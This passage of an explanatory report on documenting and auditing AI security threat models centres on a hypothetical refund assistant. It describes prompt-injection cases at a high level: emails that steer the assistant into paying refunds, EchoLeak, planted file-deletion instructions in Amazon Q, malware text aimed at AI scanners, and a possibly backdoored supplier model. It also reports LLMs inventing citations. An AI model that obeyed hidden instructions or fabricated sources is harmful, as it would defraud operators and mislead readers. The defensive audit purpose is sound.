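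An outsider can follow most of this, and the authors published the diagram and the list of threats. However, the paper's introduction refers to 58 papers and its account of the search refers to 65, so an auditor would check the appended search protocol to find out what happened to the other seven.

When experts have to supply numbers, Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives four figures: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them privately, and the organisers combine the revised figures. The valuable records for an auditor are both rounds of estimates and the written reasons, because a final average alone would hide any disagreement.

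### Putting numbers on a chain of events

Frontier threat models often concern harms with few precedents, so they rely heavily on expert judgement. Researchers at SaferAI developed the method in Murray and colleagues' paper to make that judgement explicit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, outlines this method and a second approach that uses a network of linked probabilities to set risk thresholds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the SaferAI method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

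The modellers start by combining lists of attackers, targets and types of attack. The lists in the methodology paper give 560 combinations, far too many to model. For the cyber study, the team favoured attacks that had happened before and removed unrealistic ones, near-duplicates and those where it expected AI to help little. The methodology paper acknowledges that this kind of selection favours familiar attacks over new ones, but calls the bias acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months.

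For each scenario they calculate:

*expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

To estimate the probability of success, the modellers split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics. They estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one worked, then multiply these chances together. They also considered building an attack tree for one typical computer network, and recorded why they did not: one network could not represent the variety of real ones, data at that level were sparse, and the tree would have needed too many expert estimates.

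They first make the calculation for a baseline world in which attackers get no real help from AI. The baseline figures come from sources such as police reports, government agencies, security companies and past cases, and a specialist reviews them. Then they estimate how each input would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability. Nobody can observe this change directly, so they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The cyber study used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Experts estimate how likely a criminal group with the model is to complete a given step, assuming that a particular task is the hardest the model can solve.

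### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a new model could add to ransomware attacks on small companies. In these attacks, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. All figures here are invented.

| Input | Without AI | With the model | Basis of the baseline figure | Basis of the figure with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 24 | Counted from police and industry reports | Expert judgement |
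| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 75 | Estimated from the same reports | Expert judgement |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.20 | 0.30 | Past cases, adjusted by an expert | Expert judgement |
| Chance of spreading through it, once in | 0.50 | 0.60 | Past cases, adjusted by an expert | Expert judgement |
| Chance of locking the files, after spreading | 0.90 | 0.90 | Past cases, adjusted by an expert | Carried over |
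| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 | Average of insurance claims | Judged to be unchanged |

Without AI, 9% of 1,000 attempts a year succeed (0.20 × 0.50 × 0.90), resulting in 90 successful attacks and $18 million of damage. With the model, 16.2% of 1,800 attempts succeed, resulting in about 292 successful attacks and $58.3 million of damage, a little over three times as much.

The only measurement of the new model is its benchmark score, which affects the total only through the experts' opinions about what a model with that score could do for a criminal. A single opinion can change the total substantially. If an expert thought the model would not help anybody get into a network, the chance of getting in would stay at 0.20 and the total would fall to $38.9 million. The 0.90 is carried over because Murray and colleagues do not ask for new estimates where the baseline probability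 is already 85% or more, which saves the experts' time.

The real method uses ranges instead of single figures. Suppose the curve fitted to an expert's answers runs from 15 to 75 groups, with 24 the most likely number. The formula that Murray and colleagues use for such quantities gives an average of (15 + 4 × 24 + 75) ÷ 6, or 31 groups. Using 31 instead of 24 raises the expected damage to $75.3 million, so multiplying everybody's best guesses would have understated it. A computer draws a value for every input from these curves, multiplies them and repeats this many times to produce a range of results. Each draw uses only one expert's figures, so it never mixes estimates from people who imagined different attacks.

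The calculation is different for alternative routes. If criminals can get in either by exploiting a software flaw or by deceiving an employee, and each route independently works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%.

The calculation makes three simplifications that matter for an audit. First, it gives unlisted paths a probability of zero. Murray and colleagues admit that they have not included every path, and a missing path lowers the estimate without leaving a visible gap. Second, it ignores some connections between inputs, such as the possibility that more criminals may join in once attacks succeed more often. Third, its ranges express uncertainty about average damage, so they probably understate the risk where a few rare attacks cause most of the harm.

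### How reliable are these judgements?

The experts in the cyber study disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a quantity has no upper limit. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. An LLM estimated AI's effect in the other eight scenarios.

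Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline for an input and gave a figure a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group's average and the width of their range, which might be expected to be high, ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their "state of the art" also dates from October 2025, and attackers now have access to stronger models.

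Reviewers can do better than this suggests. In the methodology paper, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, and subtler changes might have passed, but an auditor could run the same test on a team's own reviewers with little effort.

For STRIDE, the most detailed measurements come from Scandariato and colleagues, who observed 57 master's students in computer science over three years of a university course. The students worked in teams on a system for publishing newspapers online, using about 50 pages of documentation. They had three lectures of two and a half hours and a four-hour lab session, then about ten days to finish. In the first two years, the system had no security features. In the third, the students first added controls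 over who could log in and what each user could do.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41, in 10 teams | 16, in 4 teams |
| Average size of the diagram | 14 elements | 47 elements |
| Correct threats found per hour, excluding time spent writing them up | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Incorrect threats, as a share of those reported | 19% | 24% |
| Missed threats, as a share of those that applied | 64% | 69% |

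Results varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its analysis, though it also reported more incorrect threats than any other team. Another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent longer did not find more. Most students thought the method was easy or of normal difficulty and did not realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to do better.

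Two of the researchers decided which items in the threat trees applied to the system, and counted an item as missed if a team gave no example of it. A reported threat counted as correct only if it matched an item in the trees, so a real threat outside them, such as prompt injection, would have been counted as incorrect. These figures therefore measure how well students worked through a catalogue. Estimating the share of all possible threats that a STRIDE team misses needs other methods.

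The third year was a small replication by the same researchers, with one marker instead of two, and it broadly confirmed the shares of incorrect and missed threats. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) plans a further replication of STRIDE experiments with a home-monitoring system but reports no results. Tuma and Mbaka also write that the students in the original study found a high share of the threats, when they found about a third. Replication is worthwhile in this field. Tuma and Mbaka mention an experiment by Labunets and others in which a visual method of risk assessment did better than a written one at identifying threats, and a repeat that found the two equivalent.

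It is unclear how far the student results apply to professionals. Scandariato and colleagues cite studies in which students performed about as well as professionals, but the tasks were choosing software requirements and estimating delivery times. Professionals usually know their own system, which should help them. But these students had more training than most Microsoft practitioners, who had at most two hours, according to a report the study quotes. Tuma and Mbaka describe a case study in which 25 practitioners produced very accurate results with a different method. They also describe earlier work in which experts spread their attention more evenly across the STRIDE types than beginners did. The exact percentages should therefore not be applied to a company's engineers. Still, teams with the same training and documents got widely different results, which is a good reason to record who took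 part. A neat STRIDE worksheet is also weak evidence that few threats were missed.

### What the derivation field should hold

The field needs enough detail for an outsider to retrace the team's steps. Here it is for T1:

| Part | What to record | For T1 |
|---|---|---|
| Method and version | The procedure, and the edition of any checklist or catalogue | STRIDE by element, all 40 pairs, without reduction. OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 edition, all ten items. The team did not consult the list for AI agents |
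| Origin | Where the idea first came from, including any LLM that suggested it | The consultant raised prompt injection, from OWASP's item LLM01, before the team reached P1. The team then placed it under elevation of privilege at P1 |
| Input documents | Everything the team worked from, with dates | Data flow diagram and the assistant's instructions, both of 5 October 2026 |
| Participants | Who took part, and in what role | The engineers responsible for P1 and P2, and an outside security consultant who led the session. Nobody from customer support attended |
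| Date | When the team did the work | 12 October 2026 |
| Rejected candidates | Related threats that the team considered and left out, with reasons | Three, listed below |

A team can easily fill in the "origin" row inaccurately by accident. If it starts with an idea from a catalogue and later finds a place for it on the diagram, it may write "derived with STRIDE", which makes the search look more systematic than it was. For a frontier entry with probabilities, the row should also include the sources of the baseline figures and each expert's estimates from both rounds.

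The team rejected three candidates close to T1:

- **Instructions hidden in an attached image.** P1 sends only the text of an email to the model.
- **Instructions in a delivery note that the customer typed when ordering.** P1 copies only the order number, amount and date from S2.
- **A model that its supplier has secretly trained to approve refunds.** The shop has no way to check this, and the cap on refunds would limit the loss in any case.

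The team left out the image and the delivery note because of facts about P1, which an auditor can confirm in the code and a developer could change in an afternoon. Its reason for leaving out the supplier is weaker, because it found no evidence that the threat is unrealistic and just decided not to pursue it. An auditor may well ask for a separate entry.

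## What must the record show when a language model did part of the work?

LLMs can now do many of the jobs in the previous section, such as collecting attacks from papers, going through a diagram and writing up entries. If a model did any of this, an auditor needs to know which parts it did and how people checked them. Even researchers often leave this out. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026) covers 69 software engineering research tasks that used an LLM. Only 30 came with any warning about how the LLM might have affected the results.

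One unusually well-documented case is a catalogue of attacks on LLMs that researchers built with an LLM.

### From 932 papers to 507 types of attack

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract attacks from 932 papers. They finished collecting the papers in April 2026. All four authors work for the security company Palo Alto Networks. They catalogued attacks on models in use and left out attacks on their training.

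| Step | Who or what did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collect papers | Promptfoo's public database of LLM security research | 932 papers |
| Extract every named attack | Gemini | 6,366 mentions in 863 papers. The other 69 papers contained none |
| Merge different names for the same attack | Software, using more than 50 groups of names that the authors compiled by hand | 2,521 attack groups |
| Define the types of attack | The authors | 507 types, which they call leaves because they end the branches of a tree |
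| Match each group to a leaf | Gemini for 95.2% of groups, simple text matching for the rest | 2,360 groups matched. The authors reviewed the other 161 and dropped them |

Of the 507 leaves, only 401 have at least one attack group from the papers. The authors wrote the other 106, such as an attack hidden in a calendar invitation, as placeholders for attacks that no paper in the collection mentioned. Both kinds can be useful in a threat model, but an auditor can check only the 401 by seeing whether a paper in the collection describes the attack. To check a placeholder, the auditor needs either a source from outside the collection or the authors' reasoning.

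The paper is inconsistent about where the 106 leaves came from. The abstract describes them as derived from threat modelling, the main text describes them as either documented elsewhere or derived by reasoning, and an appendix calls them "documented attack types". The conclusion describes all 507 leaves in the taxonomy as extracted from the papers, which overstates the number of leaves with papers behind them by about a quarter. Labelling each leaf with its origin would prevent this confusion, as the "origin" row does for T1.

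Not all of the 401 filled leaves are reliable, because one matched group is enough to fill a leaf and Gemini sometimes matched a group to the wrong leaf. At the other extreme, 60 leaves each hold ten or more distinct techniques, and the largest, for subtly altered images, holds 126.

### What the checks can establish

Iyer and colleagues name the exact version of Gemini and publish their prompts word for word, so an auditor can see exactly what they asked for. They also set the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, to 0. In the main prompt, they told Gemini to ignore defences and broad terms such as "adversarial attacks". When that prompt timed out or the output broke off, they used a shorter one that requested only minimal detail on attacks from earlier work. Some papers may therefore have thinner records than others, so each output needs a link to the prompt that produced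 it. Iyer and colleagues also added two leaves to the list after Gemini had chosen from the original 505.

A model's saved output is better evidence than the ability to run the prompt again, because published prompts do not guarantee that anyone can repeat the work. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), which also used LLMs to help classify software weaknesses, warns that changes to commercial services limit exact re-running even when the record identifies the model.

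Human experts then checked 200 of Gemini's matches and judged 184 (92.0%) correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 87.4% to 95.0%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of judge. When two experts separately reviewed a shared sample, one accepted 92% of the matches and the other only 72%, which is far below the interval. They differed mostly because the second expert wanted a more specific leaf. Accuracy also varied by subject and was 73.3% for attacks that extract private information, although that figure comes from only 15 cases.

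The shared sample contained 115 attacks. To measure how well the two experts agreed, the authors used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when reviewers accept nearly everything. Two reviewers who each approve 90% of entries at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

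The experts chose the same leaf for 70.4% of the attacks, with a kappa of 0.70. The two numbers are almost equal because people rarely pick the same one of 507 leaves by chance. When the leaves were grouped into a coarser grid of 24 cells, the experts agreed on 86.1%, with a kappa of 0.84. These are good results, but both experts were reviewing Gemini's answer rather than classifying the attacks from scratch, so a convincing wrong answer could have persuaded them both.

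As a further check, a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, received the same 200 attacks and prompt. It chose the same leaf as Gemini for 63.0% of the attacks and the same cell for 80.5%. For the attacker's target, which has only four options, the two models agreed on 94.5%. The broad pattern therefore does not depend on one company's model. But two models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake. The second model also did not reread the papers, so it could not find attacks that Gemini had missed.

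One expert checked 13 papers for attacks that Gemini had missed. The papers described 85 attacks in enough detail to count, and Gemini had found 76 of them, a recall of 89.4%. All 76 were genuine attacks. The study gives no confidence interval for recall. The formula it used for accuracy would put recall between about 81% and 94%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the attacks came from so few papers. The expert also already had Gemini's output when reading eight of the 13 papers, which makes a missed attack easier to overlook.

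All nine attacks that Gemini missed were lesser-known, and some were described in the same paragraph and at the same length as a famous attack it found. This pattern is awkward for threat modelling, because a team hopes a model will find threats its own engineers have not heard of.

A human list is also an imperfect standard. In *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026), a study of mobile-network security, an LLM produced 125 items missing from the human annotators' list. Someone has to check such items against the source papers before counting them as errors or discoveries.

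Iyer and colleagues also checked the sources in two ways. In a sample of 100 attacks that Gemini had attributed to an earlier paper, 72 attributions were correct, 14 were wrong and 14 were ambiguous, and they advise users to treat the attribution field as approximate. They also found that their collection contained only eight of the 26 papers on their subject in an independent survey's reference list, although other papers in the collection described the attacks from the missing 18.

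### What the benchmarks leave untested

The rows of the 24-cell grid are four targets based on STRIDE: getting past a model's safety training, hijacking the system or its tools, extracting information and disrupting the service. The six columns are techniques, each defined by the defence it gets around. T1 fits the cell for hijacking through instructions hidden in outside data, and that cell has 45 leaves.

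The paper's main finding is that three well-known benchmarks of attacks on LLMs cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench covers four, two of them only partly, and all four concern safety training. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test hidden instructions that hijack a system or extract information. Three further benchmarks added no new cells. None of the six benchmarks includes attacks that disrupt a service, although one published attack makes a model produce up to 46 times as much text while still answering correctly. An email that did this to the refund assistant could run up a large bill with the shop's supplier.

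The percentage depends heavily on whether it counts cells or leaves. The six covered cells contain about 80% of the leaves, because researchers have concentrated on the same areas as the benchmarks. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, and argue that a large number of leaves reflects research interest rather than danger. That is reasonable, but neither figure measures the share of real attacks. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, similarly points out that without a formal taxonomy, outside auditors cannot tell whether the jailbreaks chosen for a test (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) represent the range of possible ones.

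The paper states that the three main benchmarks have no cells of the grid in common, but its own table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two. One of these cells, for extracting information through hidden instructions, contains no leaves. The paper calls this a gap in the literature, yet two published benchmarks test exactly that attack. The pipeline must have either missed the attack or put it under another heading.

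Because the authors mapped the benchmarks by reading the documentation themselves, Gemini's mistakes do not affect the 25%. They also acknowledge that companies may have private tests that cover more cells, that the papers are all in English, and that Promptfoo does not publish its rules for including papers. The same model did both the extraction and nearly all the matching, so if it consistently missed a whole category, the results would not show it.

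The study also found that researchers use many names for the same attack. GCG, an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests, appears under 29 names across 376 papers. A team that asks an LLM for a list of threats can easily get the same threat three times under different names. Recording each threat's catalogue identifier alongside its name helps an auditor spot duplicates.

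### Models that draft the whole threat model

Extraction from papers produces a general catalogue, but other tools draft threats for a particular system. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Amazon Web Services that reads an application's source code and produces threats, attack trees and suggested responses. The tool also matches each attack step to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK. The researchers ran it on seven sample applications with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared it with a single agent that used the same model to do everything in one conversation.

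| Average per application | ThreatForest | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of threat descriptions | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Share of acceptable ATT&CK matches | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Quality of responses | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps | 240 | 87 |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |

On the quality scale, 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. ThreatForest covered much more ground, but the simpler single-agent method did as well or better on most individual items. ThreatForest scored low on ATT&CK matches because it used a small program that compares the wording of texts, while the single agent used the LLM. *SMSI* (2026) tested both approaches on 419 known software flaws and found a similar gap. An LLM's first choice of technique was right for 51.8% of the flaws, compared with 13.1% for the same text-comparison program.

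An auditor might also notice that ThreatForest produced exactly 12 threats for each of seven applications, from a factory system to a travel-booking site. Systems this different are unlikely to face the same number of threats, so the number probably comes from the tool's instructions.

LLMs also did the grading. Three raters scored each item, and a fourth could lower their scores but not raise them. The raters agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78 on the ATT&CK matches. A judge from a different model family usually came within one grade of the panel, but matched it exactly only about half the time and tended to grade higher. These checks show that the grades were fairly consistent, but the graders could still share a mistake with the model that wrote the threats. For example, if both treated it as given that an online shop always has an employee approve refunds, the model would leave out T1 and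 the graders would not mark it as missing.

Leo and colleagues acknowledged this risk and planned for human experts to confirm the grades, but the published scores do not depend on that review. They did not measure how often the tool invented threats. The most common fault their graders found in threat descriptions was a reference to a component the application did not have.

ThreatForest's design is more useful to an auditor than its scores. ThreatForest saves the result of every stage in a readable file and can pause at three points for a person to correct the work. Simple programs check that each threat refers to a real component, but they can't check whether the threat makes sense.

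### Grading against known flaws

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested two threat modeling tools on two applications that other developers had deliberately filled with security flaws. They gave diagrams and descriptions of both applications to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which runs on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's older tool, which applies fixed STRIDE rules. A human expert, rather than an LLM, then judged which of the 70 known flaws each tool's threats covered. ThreMoLIA covered 65 and Microsoft's tool 39.

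The second application, a mock bank, had ten flaws in its AI customer-support feature, which is similar to the refund assistant. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, while the best versions of ThreMoLIA covered them all. If a tool designed before LLM products doesn't report T1, a team should therefore not take that as evidence that T1 is absent.

The 65 is a best case because it combines the results of two ways of prompting the model about the bank. With only the better of the two, the total would have been 61. More documentation did not always help. The model covered 54 of the bank's 63 flaws with some extra documents and 52 with more. The researchers did not penalise false threats, and they were testing their own tool. GPT-5 may also have seen the applications in training, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk.

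Earlier results were weaker. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 LLM-written threat models with those of human novices and experts. The tools did worst on the threats that experts had identified, and the choice of prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2025) found that models such as GPT-4o usually labelled eavesdropping on a mobile network as information disclosure but missed the spoofing and tampering it could lead to.

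These findings are now mainly of historical interest, since even GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025. A team with a current model would probably get better results, but there is little direct evidence of how much better. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026), a review from November, included only three studies of threat modelling and found that they covered few kinds of system.

### What to record

Many published statements about AI use are too vague for an audit. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) is typical. It names the "GPT-5 family" and Claude Opus 4.7 as writing and coding tools and affirms full human oversight, but it doesn't specify which passages or code came from a model or what the author changed. The statement is much more precise about Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was part of the experiment. It gives the temperature and explains that the model turned 60 templates into 300 test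 variants. A threat model needs that level of detail for any LLM that influenced its entries.

Suppose that the shop's engineers used an LLM to write a fuller description of T1 after their session on 12 October:

| Part | What to record | For T1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the LLM did | Turned the session notes into a full description. It did not suggest the threat |
| Model and version | The exact identifier, not only the product name | drafter-4, release of 1 September 2026 (an invented model, separate from E2) |
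| Prompt | The full text, including any retries | One prompt, saved with the entry. No retries |
| Inputs | Every document the model received, with dates | Session notes of 12 October. Data flow diagram and the assistant's instructions, both of 5 October |
| Settings | Temperature, access to tools or the web, and number of runs | Default temperature, no tools or web access, three runs |
| Raw output | Every run, unedited | Three drafts of 13 October, in a folder that nobody can edit |
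| Human edits | What people changed, and why | The engineer responsible for P1 chose the second draft and deleted a reference to a fraud-scoring service, which the shop does not have. The engineer added that P1 passes on refund requests without an employee's approval |
| Acceptance | Who accepted the entry, when and on what basis | The engineer responsible for P2, on 14 October, after reading P2's code and confirming that it does not wait for an employee's approval |

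Unused drafts are worth keeping because the threats listed can differ from run to run, as the ThreMoLIA results show. If no LLM took part, the entry should record that, since an auditor cannot tell what an empty field means. The entry can be less detailed for minor tasks such as correcting spelling.

### When the human review was cursory

The last row may prove very little, because an engineer with 50 entries to approve in one morning can sign them all without reading any. Even a careful reviewer may be less independent than the signature suggests. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* warns that an LLM's suggestion can shape how people interpret the evidence even when they make the final decision.

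The objection is right about signatures, so the record should include evidence of the review itself. The most useful evidence is a reason that depends on the shop's own system. The engineer who accepted T1 names a fact about P2 that somebody else can look up in the code, whereas "plausible and relevant" would fit almost any threat. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a plan for an experiment on how people judge threats, similarly requires participants to write a short justification for every threat they consider realistic. The researchers also save the participants' exchanges with the LLM.

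The wording of an entry can also reveal a poor review. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti argue in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that a good description is specific to the system and explains why the threat matters. If an accepted entry in an online shop's threat model could apply to any online shop, or mentions a component that the shop does not have, the reviewer probably did not read it closely.

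Recording rejected suggestions and the time of each decision also helps show whether the reviewer checked the model's work, though neither is conclusive. A reviewer who accepted everything may have had excellent drafts. The team can test the review by planting a few false entries, as the SaferAI researchers did with their falsified probabilities. It can also ask a reviewer to list the threats to one component before seeing the model's list, so that at least part of the review is independent.

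A determined team could still fake all of this, and an LLM could write convincing versions of the reviewer's reasons. But signing a false reason about P2 is riskier than signing without giving one, because an auditor can check the reason against the code.

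## What makes a citation good evidence for a threat?

An auditor can check a claim about P2 by reading P2's code. Many entries also rely on facts from outside the company, such as a published attack or a reported theft, which need citations. An accurate citation can still be poor evidence if the source supports a weaker claim than the one in the entry.

### What a source can support

An entry can make up to five claims about an attack:

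| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What the claim would be for T1 |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible | A paper or argument that explains how it works | Text in an email can steer an LLM |
| It worked on a named model or product | A test report with the version, the date and the number of attempts | An email made a particular assistant misuse one of its tools |
| It has happened | An investigation, a court record or a victim's statement | A criminal has obtained money from a company's assistant |
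| It applies to this system | Code, settings or a test of the system itself | The shop's own assistant would pay |
| It has a given likelihood or severity | Counts of attempts and losses, or recorded expert estimates | Somebody will try it this year, and the shop could lose a stated amount |

Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another. For example, a theft from one shop does not show that another shop is exposed, and a shop may be exposed to an attack that no criminal has tried.

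Claims also tend to get stronger as people retell them. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled test in which a security company's testers started from one compromised employee account, used Microsoft's Copilot assistant to help them take over the chief executive's account, and arranged a fraudulent transfer of about a quarter of a million dollars. ThreatCluster, a news aggregator, summarised this as "$247,500 stolen" in *Microsoft Copilot Accounts Compromised for CEO Impersonation and Fraud*. It also mentioned that the work was a proof of concept, but a team that copied only the summary would record the test as a real theft.

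The phrase "real-world" causes similar trouble. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, credits the MITRE ATLAS catalogue with 57 "real-world case studies". Many of them are exercises by researchers, according to the catalogue's data file, MITRE ATLAS's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026). One is EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email make Copilot leak a company's data without anyone opening the message. The paper on it has "real-world" in its title because the target was a product in commercial use. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that anybody exploited it. An entry should therefore specify whether the target was real, the attacker was real, or both.

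Figures for severity are especially hard to reuse. ATLAS repeats a worst-case estimate by the security company Sysdig that stolen access to one LLM could cost its owner up to $46,000 a day. The estimate is for a Claude 2 model that Anthropic has since retired. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 papers and gives each threat a severity level. These ratings can help a team decide what to read first, but they could not account for the shop's cap on refunds. The shop must calculate its own maximum loss from the cap and the number of refunds P2 will pay before somebody notices.

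### How MITRE ATLAS grades techniques

ATLAS added a "maturity" grade to its techniques in September 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

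These levels roughly match the first three claims in the table. They do not cover the other two, which depend on the system and its owner.

In the July 2026 data, each technique has a description, references, a grade, and the dates it was created and last changed. Case studies have separate records, which list the actor, the target, the date and its precision, and the type ("Incident" or "Exercise"). Most incident records also list who reported the incident. There is no separate field for the model's version, so an auditor usually has to look for it in the linked reports.

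The grade for T1 depends on which technique the team cites. MITRE ATLAS grades both prompt injection as a whole and its direct form, in which the attacker is the LLM's user, as Realized. It grades the indirect form, in which the model takes in hostile text from another source, as only Demonstrated. T1 is indirect because the email reaches the model through the mailbox and P1. If the team cited the general technique, it would be using evidence from a different attack. PromptRiskDB's *Indirect*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS page, lists 13 case studies for the indirect form, all of them exercises.

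The difference matters in practice because the ATLAS website now lets users filter techniques by maturity. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents the filter as a way to prioritise emerging or mature threats. A team that kept only the Realized techniques would exclude the one that best fits T1.

A grade can also be too low. MITRE ATLAS rates phishing with deepfakes (AI-generated voices or video of real people) as Feasible, the lowest grade. Yet its description of the technique cites several reported frauds, including one that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Under the published definitions, those cases would justify a grade of Realized.

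ATLAS also uses the label "Incident" for attacks that are not known to have succeeded. In July 2025 somebody inserted instructions to delete users' files into Amazon's Q coding extension, and Amazon distributed them in an official release, but a syntax error prevented them from running. In another case, malware contained text meant to persuade AI security tools that it was harmless, but the researchers who found it could not get the trick to work on the models they tested. ATLAS labels both as incidents. The malware case looks like indirect prompt injection by a real attacker, and a technique can be graded Realized if it was used, even if it failed, so the grade for T1's technique is open to argument. An auditor who cares whether that grade is right should read the case studies too.

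### Pointing to the exact passage

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks described in other documents. In March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). The database links each risk to its source's title and authors, with quotations and page numbers (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*).

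Page numbers are easy to add to a threat model's citations, and they save an auditor a lot of time. It can take an hour to check a reference to a 60-page report, but only a minute to check a quotation cited to page 14.

The quotation shows only that a document described the risk. The document might have reported an experiment, or it might have included the risk because it sounded plausible. The 1,725 entries also overlap, because different documents use different words for the same concern, which is partly why Slattery and colleagues built the repository. A team that finds a risk there should follow the link and cite whatever evidence the original document contains.

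### What intelligence analysts must record

American intelligence agencies have a problem similar to that of threat modellers. Their analysts make judgements about events that may not happen, often from sources that most readers cannot see. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets the rules for their analysts' reports in two directives.

ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite a source whenever a particular judgement depends on it. They should use the most original source available and give its originator, title, date and page, where there is one. Analysts must also explain a source's relevance if it would not be clear to a reader who opened it. Background reading that does not affect a judgement goes in a separate list, which prevents a long bibliography from looking like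 strong support.

The directive also calls for a "source descriptor", a short account of anything that affects the source's quality, such as its age, whether its author had direct access to the facts, and any motive or bias. For Barracuda's test, a descriptor might read, "A company that sells email security ran this controlled test. The testers began with control of an employee's account." This descriptor would have prevented the mistake about the stolen money. For complex reports, ODNI strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, including which ones matter most and where they conflict.

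Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood concerns the event, and analysts express it in fixed terms. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, for example, and "likely" means 55–80%. Confidence concerns the basis for the judgement, such as the amount and quality of the evidence. The directive prohibits stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them. The shop could write:

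*An attacker is likely to try T1 within a year. The team has low confidence in this judgement because it has no records of past attempts.*

Without the second sentence, a reader might assume that "likely" came from data.

Neither directive was written for AI security, and a company does not need all of their procedures. A newer standard deals with public and commercial sources. FAS, an American research group that archives these documents, dates it to December 2024. According to Pangea Research, the standard covers how to cite a social media post and document the use of an AI tool.

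### Failures an auditor should look for

The most basic failure is a real source that does not support the claim. Medicine has the best measurements of how often this happens. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations, or statements that cite a source. Of these, 16.9% were wrong, and about half of the errors were major. Accuracy had not improved in recent years. Iyer and colleagues found a similar error rate in attributions made by an LLM. The rate for threat models could be higher or lower, but they rarely go through the peer review that medical papers do.

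Loose vocabulary makes the problem worse in LLM security. Moia and colleagues note that researchers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. A paper that tested only jailbreaks would be weak support for T1, because getting past a model's safety rules is different from hijacking a company's assistant.

LLMs also invent references. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research Using Large Language Models* (Linardon et al., 2025) examined literature reviews written by GPT-4o. Of their 176 references, 35 (19.9%) did not exist, and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors. Invented references also get past expert reviewers. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 of them in roughly 50 (about 1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.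 GPT-4o is now an old model. Models that search the web should invent fewer references, but they can still attach a real link to a claim that the page does not support. An auditor should therefore read the relevant passages, not just check that the links work.

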